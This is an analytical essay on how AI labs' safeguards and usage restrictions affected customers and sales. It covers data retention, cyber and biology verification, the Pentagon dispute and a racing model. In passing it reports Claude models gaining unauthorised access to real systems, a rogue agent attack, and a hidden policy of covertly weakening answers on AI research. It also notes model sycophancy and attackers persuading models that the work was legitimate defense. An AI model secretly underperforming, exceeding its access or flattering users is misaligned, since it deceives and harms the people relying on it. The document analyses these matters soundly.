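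The risk was probably smaller than for the same number of unknown customers. The exception covers internal use by organisations that Anthropic has vetted, many of which have large security teams, and the real-time classifiers still checked every request. But vetting a bank doesn't stop a thief from using the bank's API key or an AI agent from going beyond its instructions. The latter was a concern that summer, as Anthropic had reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

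No public evidence links an attack to the gap. That is weak reassurance, since the missing monitoring is what would have found one.

Under the June rule, Anthropic monitored only the customers who accepted it, and the model was off sale for 19 of the 84 days before the exception. Firms that refused took their work to places with less monitoring, at least until September. A rule that nominally covers every request may catch less than a looser one that more customers accept, but nobody can compare the two without knowing how much work went elsewhere.

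### What churn figures would add

Anthropic hasn't said how many customers had ZDR in June, how many of them turned retention on, or how many reduced their spending. Fable's small share of sales in July doesn't establish the rule's effect, because price alone could account for it. The named firms are weak evidence too, because journalists tend to hear from companies with strong views, and a handful of cases can't show whether the rule cost Anthropic 0.1 percent of its revenue or 5 percent.

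Anthropic could make a fair estimate of how much the retention rule reduced Fable sales from its own records. In September only some ZDR customers became eligible for the exception, while both groups got the same new model at the same price. Suppose Fable's share of spending on Claude rose from 5 to 15 percent among the eligible customers and from 5 to 8 percent among the rest. The 7-point difference between those increases would be roughly the share lost to the rule. The eligible firms are probably larger and might have bought more of the new model anyway, so it would be best to compare firms of similar size in the same industry.

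Even that would count only the work that came back to Anthropic. Its September figures won't show whether Nvidia keeps its supply chain on Nemotron or whether Palantir's customers have settled on Astra.

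## Which usage restrictions lasted, and which were withdrawn?

Anthropic stopped holding the data covered by its retention rule but kept the monitoring the rule was meant to support. Labs have also limited what customers may do with a model, and sometimes who may buy it. One of these limits lasted about a day in its original form, while others are still in force. To compare them, it helps to know what the lab restricted, which customers bore the burden, whether they could see it, and what they could use instead.

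### Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed on page 13 of a 319-page system card that the model would deliberately weaken its answers, without telling the user, when a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Examples included requests for help designing AI chips or building the software that trains a model across many processors.

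*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an Interconnects essay by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the original text. Anthropic planned to weaken answers by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or making small changes to its parameters. It wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also work on people willing to break the terms.

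Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations, according to the original wording reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If those organisations made up the full 0.1 percent and each sent an average number of requests, the limit would have weakened the responses to 30 percent of their requests. AI developers probably send more requests than the average customer, so the true share was likely lower, but the limit would still have fallen almost entirely on a few customers.

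The protest began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage", and that several AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected. Anthropic reversed the policy late Wednesday evening, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

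Anthropic's explanation appears in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the lab has to make it robust, which takes time. They can't probe a hidden safeguard this way, so the lab can target it more narrowly and release it sooner. The company called its use of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

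But hiding the safeguard from attackers also hid it from honest customers. If a researcher's training software failed, the researcher would be unable to tell whether Fable had made an ordinary mistake or the safeguard had limited its help. Customers could doubt every answer about building models, even though the limit applied to only 0.03 percent of requests. Academics who wanted to measure Fable's abilities had the same problem.

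Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped concealing it. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes a classifier that passes flagged requests to an Opus model, as the cyber and biology classifiers do. The restriction still applies to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, and users can now see when it takes effect.

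Making the safeguards visible had drawbacks for customers. Anthropic warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, it also charges for requests that the AI-development, biology or distillation classifiers block before the model produces any output. Attackers now have to pay to probe these classifiers, but honest customers also pay when their requests are blocked by mistake.

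Anthropic changed course too quickly to have seen any effect on sales. Two days later the US government's order took Fable off the market, so nobody can isolate the protest's effect in later sales figures either. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully repair trust. He also said the episode had motivated his colleagues who build open models. These customers have the best alternative, since they can build their own models.

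### Verification for security work

The labs have kept their restrictions on cybersecurity but given more users access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported in June that the expansion would bring the number of organisations with access to about 200, so about 50 had it before. By the autumn Anthropic was accepting applications even from individuals on a paid plan.

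OpenAI had aimed for wider access from the start. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). These figures were targets, so they don't show how many people OpenAI admitted. It relied more on verifying users and less on limiting the model. In May it began a limited preview of a specialised model, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

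Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three levels:

| Level | Intended work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
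| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Earlier in October Anthropic had aimed to answer every application within seven business days. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the researcher Helton reported getting approval a few days after registering for an earlier version of the programme. This suggests that verification can be fairly quick for defensive work, though one applicant's experience doesn't establish a typical wait.

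A penetration-testing firm has to wait longer. It needs Red Team access, which currently takes at least two weeks, and then separate approval to use Claude on its clients' systems, which takes about another week. It can't yet get approval to sell a product that lets customers prompt the model themselves.

To qualify for Red Team access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must also have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. These rules exclude a skilled tester who has just started a business alone, even if the work is legitimate. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

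The approval process can seem far too heavy for a small task. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. Claude found one that needed a single line of code to fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer objected that applying for approval meant waiting several days, handing over a passport or other ID, and losing any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of getting it.

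Some of these complaints are stronger than others. The target for defensive work is now two days, and organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal use. Anthropic also says that patching known problems doesn't require verification, so the block was probably a mistake. But an engineer who is blocked still has to prove their identity, use a weaker model or leave the flaw in place.

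Verification also fails when a customer needs help immediately. In July 2026 the security team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, was investigating an attack by a rogue OpenAI agent. The team asked frontier models to analyse the logs, but safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. According to SANS's *SEC536*, the team then used an open-weight model on its own machines.

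This is better evidence than an angry post, because a customer moved a legitimate task elsewhere. Even a two-day approval would have been too slow, so a security team has to apply before it knows it will need access. Hugging Face is an unusual customer, though, because it already had the skills and equipment to run an open model. Its business is also built around open models, and its co-founder Clement Delangue used the incident to argue for unrestricted ones.

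According to the security publication teiss, the labs hesitate to loosen these safeguards because attackers in recent breaches had persuaded AI models that the work was legitimate defense.

### The slower opening for biologists

Restrictions on biology have been harder to lift than those on cybersecurity. Anthropic still advises against using any Fable model for professional biology research or drug development. When it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted seats for a year, it limited those working in biology and chemistry to Opus models, so they could not use its strongest model for their main work.

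Some researchers can get around this limit through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic didn't say how many participants it had enrolled by September.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. A scientist at a large drug company may have a way to get fewer restrictions that isn't open to an independent researcher with the same question.

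These users can see when Anthropic passes a request to a weaker model, and Opus can still do some of their work. They can also try another lab or an open-weight model. There are no public figures on how many have, so it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic has lost many biologists or only frustrated them.

### The bar on Chinese-controlled companies

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, wherever they operated, knowing it would lose revenue. It had already refused to sell Claude inside China, but Chinese companies could still buy it through foreign subsidiaries. The new rule covered any firm more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported region.

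An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the decision would cost "low hundreds of millions of dollars". In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

Anthropic's revenue was running at slightly more than $5 billion a year in August 2025. If the executive meant $200 million to $300 million a year, the company gave up roughly 4 to 6 percent of its sales. That is similar to what the lab in the worked example might lose by raising its prices by 4 or 5 percent. But Anthropic intended these customers to leave, so their complaints gave it no reason to change the rule.

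The eventual loss could be much larger. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. If the barred companies' spending had grown at the same rate, $200 million in lost annual sales would have become $1.8 billion. Their spending might well have grown more slowly, since cheap Chinese models were improving quickly.

The companies knew about the restriction and had alternatives. Zhipu AI soon offered Claude users free tokens to switch to its own model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of evading the restriction by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said at the time that it still didn't sell to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The restriction was still in place after five months, but it was hard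 to enforce.

### OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT

OpenAI gave way much faster when its own consumers objected. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model many people liked for its warmth, from ChatGPT. OpenAI presented the change mainly as a way to simplify the product, so it was only partly a safety measure. But GPT-4o was known for flattering users, and that April OpenAI had withdrawn an update to it for being too agreeable.

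Users could see that the model had disappeared, and many said they had lost something like a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore it for paying subscribers, but free users didn't get it back.

The following month OpenAI started sending emotionally sensitive messages to models it considered safer, even when a subscriber had chosen GPT-4o. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, explained that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked. The switch was harder to see than the removal, because a subscriber who didn't ask might notice only a change in tone.

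OpenAI estimated in October that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. The routing was meant to protect such users, but it also affected an unknown number who were only discussing their feelings.

OpenAI kept the routing, but in early October it began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, which answered faster than the reasoning models it had used at first. Altman later acknowledged that the company's caution had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He promised looser rules, including erotic content for verified adults in December, but OpenAI then postponed the erotic content.

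The return of GPT-4o was also temporary. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and on 13 February it permanently removed it from ChatGPT. OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised plenty of notice.

The 0.1 percent figure understates GPT-4o's importance to subscribers, because only paying customers could choose it. OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly users and 50 million consumer subscribers that February. If the same proportions hold for daily use, 0.1 percent of all users would be about 1.8 percent of subscribers. Losing all of them would have hurt OpenAI a little, but far less than the protest suggested.

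ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users just before GPT-5 came out, so its audience grew by almost 30 percent over those six months. The changes therefore didn't cause a mass departure, but growth that large could easily hide the loss of 1.8 percent of subscribers. Card data like those Egan and colleagues collected could show whether cancellations rose more in August 2025 than they usually do after a model launch.

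### What the labs gave up

The table compares the restrictions on the same four points and adds what happened to each.

| Restriction | Who bore it | Could they see it? | Alternatives | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker answers on frontier AI development | A few AI developers and researchers | At first no, now yes | Opus, rival models, open models | Anthropic dropped the concealment and kept the limit |
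| Advanced security work | Security teams and independent researchers | Yes | Verification, weaker models, open models | Labs kept the limits and admitted more people |
| Professional biology | Scientists and drug developers | Yes | Opus, limited verified access, other suppliers | Anthropic opened basic topics and kept the professional limits |
| Sales to Chinese-controlled firms | Those firms | Yes | Chinese models | Still in force in February 2026 |
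| Removal of GPT-4o | ChatGPT users attached to it | Yes | GPT-5, rival chatbots | OpenAI reversed it for subscribers, then removed the model for good |
| Routing of sensitive chats | People in distress and others the system flagged | Only if they asked | Rival chatbots | OpenAI kept it but used a faster model |

None of these labs permanently abandoned the main restriction. They changed how visible it was, how much it covered, when it began or who could get an exemption. The outcome of Anthropic's retention rule was similar.

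Lost revenue doesn't explain which decisions the labs reversed. Anthropic kept its ban on Chinese-controlled companies, which had the largest known cost, but changed the hidden limit, which affected 0.03 percent of traffic. Concealment doesn't fully explain the reversals either, because OpenAI kept a routing system that many users couldn't easily see.

A better explanation for the two fast reversals is that they were easy to make. Anthropic already had classifiers that could pass requests to Opus, and OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for its API customers. Each company could give protesters much of what they wanted in a day or two. To open biology to everyone, Anthropic would have had to either accept a danger it considered serious or spend months improving its classifiers.

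Six cases are too few to prove this, and they drew attention partly because people complained. A lab may have quietly dropped other restrictions after a large customer objected in private, and those would not appear in the table.

Online protest is also weak evidence of lost sales. People who write angry posts may keep paying, and a company can move its work to another lab without telling anyone. The protest over GPT-4o was very large, yet few people were still choosing the model six months later. Hugging Face's security team did move a task to another model, but the public probably heard about it only because the attack was news.

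### Did looser rules win customers for Grok?

If safeguards drive customers away, a supplier with looser safeguards should attract some of them. Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, offers a partial test. In August 2025 it launched an image generator for its model Grok with a "spicy" mode that allowed sexual content most competitors banned.

In late December, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and British and European regulators opened investigations.

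xAI first limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that it would stop Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Its loosest policy had therefore lasted about five months. The company avoided the cost of a safeguard at launch, then had to add one in a hurry with regulators watching.

Business adoption of xAI rose in 2026, but at the wrong time for the image tools to explain it. Ramp Economics Lab found that the share of American businesses paying xAI rose by 0.94 percentage points in July, to 4 percent. This was its fastest growth since July 2025, the month before the image generator came out, so growth was slower in every month when the image tools were at their most permissive.

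The next large increase came in October 2026, when adoption rose 2.2 points to 6.3 percent, nine months after the company tightened its image rules. September's share was therefore about 4.1 percent, hardly changed since July.

Anthropic, which had some of the strictest safeguards of any lab, gained 1.1 percentage points in July to reach 43.5 percent of businesses. xAI grew by about 31 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for Anthropic, but Anthropic still had almost 11 times as many business customers. A firm that started paying xAI could also keep paying Anthropic.

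These figures only rule out a large, immediate gain among businesses. The image tools may have attracted individual users, whom Ramp doesn't count, and the outcry may have driven away companies that would otherwise have bought Grok. Price could have mattered more than the image tools or the outcry, since xAI had already won a large share of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025 by subsidising its coding model.

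Most businesses have little use for a tool that digitally undresses people in photos, so Grok is weak evidence of how many would choose a supplier with looser rules on security or biology research. A better test would be whether companies whose requests Claude's cyber classifiers often blocked were more likely than similar companies to start paying for Grok. Ramp's spending records could show which firms started paying xAI, but only Anthropic knows how often it blocked their requests.

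## Can safety win customers as well as lose them?

Grok's looser rules did not obviously attract many business customers, but stricter rules don't necessarily attract them either. Whether a safeguard appeals to customers depends largely on whom it protects. Some safeguards protect the buyer by preventing mistakes, keeping intruders out or protecting confidential information. Others, such as a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons, protect the public, and a bank that uses the model to answer client emails benefits from them hardly more than anyone else does.

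### Who benefits from a safeguard

Suppose a leak of client data would cost the bank $10 million, and better security lowers the yearly chance of a leak from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The reduction is worth $50,000 a year to the bank, or 5.7 percent of the $876,000 it spends on the model. The better security has a negative h because it affects the bank like a 5.7 percent price cut.

Now suppose a classifier lowers the chance of someone using the model for a $10 billion attack on the public, also from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The public gains $50 million a year. If the bank would suffer one ten-thousandth of the damage, its share of the gain is $5,000, or 0.6 percent of its bill. But this protection is what economists call an external benefit. The bank gets it whether or not it buys from this lab, so it has no financial reason to pay even the $5,000.

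Buyers also have trouble judging the safety they would be paying for. The bank can measure a model's error rate by checking a few thousand emails. But it may not learn how well a lab keeps secrets until after a leak, and it will never see an attack on strangers that a classifier prevented. Labs publish test results for their classifiers, but few customers can check them. To most buyers, a lab that spends heavily on protecting the public looks like any other, except that its model may refuse more requests.

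Some safeguards protect customers as well as the public. Monitoring across conversations, for example, protects a bank against stolen API keys and the public against attacks. This may be one reason large banks helped Anthropic design its new version of this monitoring.

A customer might also pay to protect strangers because it believes that is right, but only if it knows what the lab is doing. In February 2026, millions of people learned about two of Anthropic's limits through the company's public fight with the US government.

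### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

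That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous attacks. The second argument was partly about protecting the buyer, since an unreliable weapon endangers the army that uses it, but the department disagreed.

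These limits added no operating overhead because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce the limits technically.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He warned that if it did not, he would label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

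The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Fortune (2026) reported that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified military systems, though OpenAI said it had sought similar protections. In early March the department formally excluded Anthropic under two laws.

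Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| Measure | What it barred | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The president's order | Federal agencies using Anthropic's products | A California judge ruled it unlawful in August |
| Hegseth's order | Military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | The same judge ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252, a military procurement law | Anthropic supplying national security systems | The same judge set it aside |
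| Exclusion under a 2018 supply chain security law | Claude in the department's systems, including through contractors | A federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in September |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's case rested on the fear that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company couldn't access a model once the department had installed it. Lin noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

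The appeals court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the 2018 law as covering any supplier that shapes a product in a way that denies the government some of its functions, even with "noble intentions". It answered the point about access by noting that Anthropic trains each new version and the department can't keep using old ones forever. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered only deliberate subversion and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

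Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the 2018 exclusion remains in force.

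### The business Anthropic lost

The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services were among the agencies that started cutting off Claude within days. An Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reported that more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about continuing, and that a financial company paused its negotiations.

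Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone were at risk. The total loss could reach "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

Rao's figures were forecasts from Anthropic, which wanted an urgent injunction and got one on 26 March, before most of the losses could happen. Amodei was more reassuring to customers, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected because it applied only to the use of Claude in contracts with the department. Both statements could be true, since a nervous company might drop a supplier even when the law doesn't require it.

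Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was roughly $33 billion. The agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of that revenue, while a loss of $3 billion would have been about 9 percent. Nearly all the difference depends on how many other customers the government could scare away.

Customers who object to a safeguard normally buy something else. This customer also tried to make others leave, so the losses are weak evidence of what those other customers thought of the limits. A contractor that drops Claude to keep its military work, for example, may have no opinion on autonomous weapons.

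The government still wanted Anthropic's best model. The department's negotiator wrote on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, after the injunction, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, according to news reports in the court record.

### The surge in consumer sign-ups

Many consumers took Anthropic's side. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis from the app-data firm Sensor Tower, estimated that Claude's daily US downloads doubled in two days, growing by 37 percent on 27 February and by another 51 percent the next day. In-app subscription revenue rose by 60 percent over the same two days. Uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled on 28 February, the day after OpenAI's deal.

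Anthropic reported more than a million sign-ups a day in the first week of March. Claude became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries.

OpenAI lost less than the uninstalls suggest. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13 percent that Saturday, but by Sunday they were only about 2 percent below the previous week, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, which made it easy for Claude to make large percentage gains.

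A week of new sign-ups could have replaced $100 million in revenue from the lost agreement within a year, but not $3 billion. A week at a million sign-ups a day brings in seven million people, most of whom probably use the free version. At the cancellation rates that Egan and colleagues found for Anthropic, a new subscriber paying $20 a month would make about six payments in the first year, or $120. Replacing $100 million would therefore have taken about 830,000 new subscribers, or 12 percent of those who signed up, which is a high share but not an impossible one. Replacing $3 billion would have taken 25 million subscribers, more than three times the number who signed up.

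The dispute wasn't the only reason for the surge. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's US store in late January. It first entered the top ten on 13 February, two weeks before the ban, after Super Bowl advertisements that criticised OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT, according to 9to5Mac. By 22 February it had slipped to the twenties, still well above its January rank. Reaching first place from there probably took far more downloads than the earlier climb, so the dispute may still have brought in most of the new users.

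These people responded to a limit meant to protect others. American users might be targets of mass surveillance, but switching to Claude wouldn't make the government less able to watch them. Most were probably expressing approval, which was easy because they could sign up for free. They knew about the limit only because the government had publicly punished Anthropic for it. A lab can't expect the same response to a better bioweapons classifier.

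### Did the consumer gain last?

Claude's audience kept growing through the spring. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) reports that visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 288 million in February and 722 million in March. By May, Claude had about 12 times as many daily mobile users in the US as at the start of the year, while ChatGPT had 12 percent fewer, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

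Few people seem to have replaced ChatGPT with Claude. Apptopia found that 66 percent of Claude's mobile users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58 percent in January. Only 3.7 percent of ChatGPT's users also used Claude.

Those overlap figures don't fit the twelvefold growth. Together with ChatGPT's 12 percent decline, they imply that Claude's audience only doubled between January and May. The most likely explanation is that Apptopia measured the overlap over a period longer than a day. If so, much of the growth in daily use came from people who already had the app and started opening it more often. A better product would explain that at least as well as a moral stand would.

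Nobody has published how many of the people who joined during the dispute stayed. Card data could show this for paying subscribers. If those who first paid in the week after 27 February cancelled at the same rate as those who first paid in January, the dispute brought Anthropic ordinary customers. A much higher cancellation rate would mean many had subscribed mainly as a protest.

### Did businesses choose Anthropic for trust or for coding?

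Anthropic also gained business customers quickly after the ban. According to Ramp Economics Lab's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026), the share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose from 24.4 percent in February to 30.6 percent in March, its largest monthly gain so far. By July the share had reached 43.5 percent, overtaking OpenAI's.

Trust is a plausible explanation. A firm that gives a supplier its code and its customers' data can't check everything the supplier does, so it looks for signs that the supplier is trustworthy. A company that gives up a government agreement to keep a promise may also be likely to keep its promises to customers. Because the refusal was expensive, it is more convincing than a statement of principles.

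But the timing doesn't support a large effect. Anthropic gained about 3.2 percentage points a month from April to July. If March would otherwise have matched that average, the dispute added about 3 points. However, February had also set a record, and the ban came on its second-last day, so March might have been just as strong without the ban.

The main rival explanation is that Claude was better at programming. VentureBeat reported that engineers and other early adopters chose Anthropic first, and that the company expanded from there to ordinary businesses. In February, Anthropic was already winning about 70 percent of first-time buyers who chose between it and OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026), published the day after the ban, reported that Anthropic's sales were already surging and that its model was popular as a programming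 assistant. *The Inference Bottleneck* puts Claude Code's share of the coding-agent market at 54 percent.

There is also slight evidence against the idea that trust wins customers. Anthropic upset customers in June with its data-retention rule and its hidden limit on AI research, yet its share of businesses kept rising in July. But few of those businesses would have had zero data retention or built AI models, so most had little reason to feel betrayed.

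The two explanations overlap because a coding agent that doesn't delete files or invent test results is both safer for its user and better at its job. A firm that says it trusts Claude may mean only that Claude's code usually works.

Several comparisons would help to separate them:

- Trust should matter most to law firms, hospitals and banks, while coding ability should matter most to firms with many engineers. Ramp could compare how fast each group adopted Claude in the weeks before and after 27 February.
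- If buyers cared mainly about coding, Anthropic should lose new customers when a rival catches up. OpenAI's newest model roughly tied Anthropic's best in November, so the share of first-time buyers who choose Anthropic over the following months will be informative.
- Anthropic could show some potential customers a page about its safety record and others a page about coding performance, choosing between them at random, and count how many in each group buy.

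The evidence so far favours coding as the main cause, though trust may add a few points. The trust businesses pay for also probably concerns reliability and their own data rather than other people's safety.

### What people choose in experiments

A conjoint experiment can put a value on a safeguard more reliably than an opinion poll, in which almost everyone can say that privacy matters without giving anything up for it. Researchers show people versions of a product that differ in several features at once, including price, and record which they prefer. To take invented numbers, if a privacy guarantee raises the share of people who choose a service by 6 percentage points and each extra dollar a month lowers it by 2, the guarantee is worth about $3 a month.

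*Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,989 Americans online. The services offered help with administration or studying, wellbeing support, friendship, or romance. Privacy affected demand, but the way people interacted with the service did not. Offering the service for free raised interest sharply, though less so for friendship and romance. The abstract puts no dollar value on privacy, and a person choosing a study assistant may care about it for different reasons than a bank does.

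Honesty is another quality that protects the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested whether people want a model that flatters and agrees with them more. Participants rated the more sycophantic version very slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a rating scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a future task, though that drop could be chance.

By comparison, participants were 5.6 points more likely to want GPT-5.2 than the older GPT-4o, so the choice of model mattered almost four times as much as the extra flattery. A lab would therefore lose nothing by making its model less sycophantic, but it shouldn't expect to gain many customers. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the protest when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, because those protesters had used the model for months and people are unlikely to form that kind of attachment during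 an experiment.

Neither experiment was about protecting strangers. Researchers could measure what businesses would pay for that by asking purchasing managers to choose between contracts that vary in price, error rate, data storage and independently tested resistance to misuse. If managers were willing to pay more for fewer errors but not for resistance to misuse, the difference would measure how far the market undervalues public safety.

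Anthropic charges 10 percent more to keep a customer's work inside the United States. Customers who pay this voluntarily must value that control at 10 percent of the bill or more, so the share of eligible customers who choose it would be better evidence of demand for this kind of protection than any survey.

### Did the 2026 incidents change what businesses bought?

An accident can show buyers a danger they couldn't see before. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests, and Hugging Face investigated an attack by a rogue OpenAI agent. Forlini reported in October that such incidents had made companies more afraid that a model would collect or publish their data without permission, so their main worry was their own secrets rather than damage to the owners of the systems the models had entered.

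Many of these companies were considering "sovereign AI", which means controlling more of their own computing, for example by running open-weight models. This keeps data away from the labs, but it doesn't stop an agent from doing damage inside the company's systems. It also requires expertise that many firms lack.

The incidents had little traceable effect on purchases. Ramp Economics Lab found that 6.1 percent of businesses that buy AI were paying for services offering open-weight models in July, up 0.2 percentage points from a month earlier. The share was 6.4 percent in its September report, so growth continued at about the same slow pace.

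A customer worried about rogue models had no obvious lab to switch to, since both leading labs had had incidents. This could explain why sales didn't change even if buyers were alarmed. A better test would check whether each lab's new orders fell relative to its rivals' in the weeks after it disclosed an incident.

Insurers and auditors could make buyers care more about safety. If an insurer charged the bank an extra $20,000 a year for using a model with a poor safety record, that would be equal to 2.3 percent of the bank's bill, even if the model mostly endangered strangers. An auditor could have a similar effect by refusing to approve the model.

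Military contractors have experienced the reverse. Trade associations told Judge Lin that the measures against Anthropic had left their members in a "compliance crisis" and that some had to rebuild products to keep their government contracts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the September ruling created further uncertainty for contractors. Contractors' lawyers now have reason to prefer a supplier that places no limits on military use, whatever the contractors' managers think of those limits.

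## When can voluntary safeguards survive competition, and when do they need common rules?

Buyers have little financial reason to pay for a safeguard that protects strangers, so a lab that adopts one usually bears some of the cost itself. How long it can keep this up depends on what its rivals do. The best-known formal version of this problem predates the market for AI models and is about a race to build a single, decisive system.

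### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to finish first. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the work, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

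Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking pays if e × s is greater than Δ, so the most safety the leader can afford is

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

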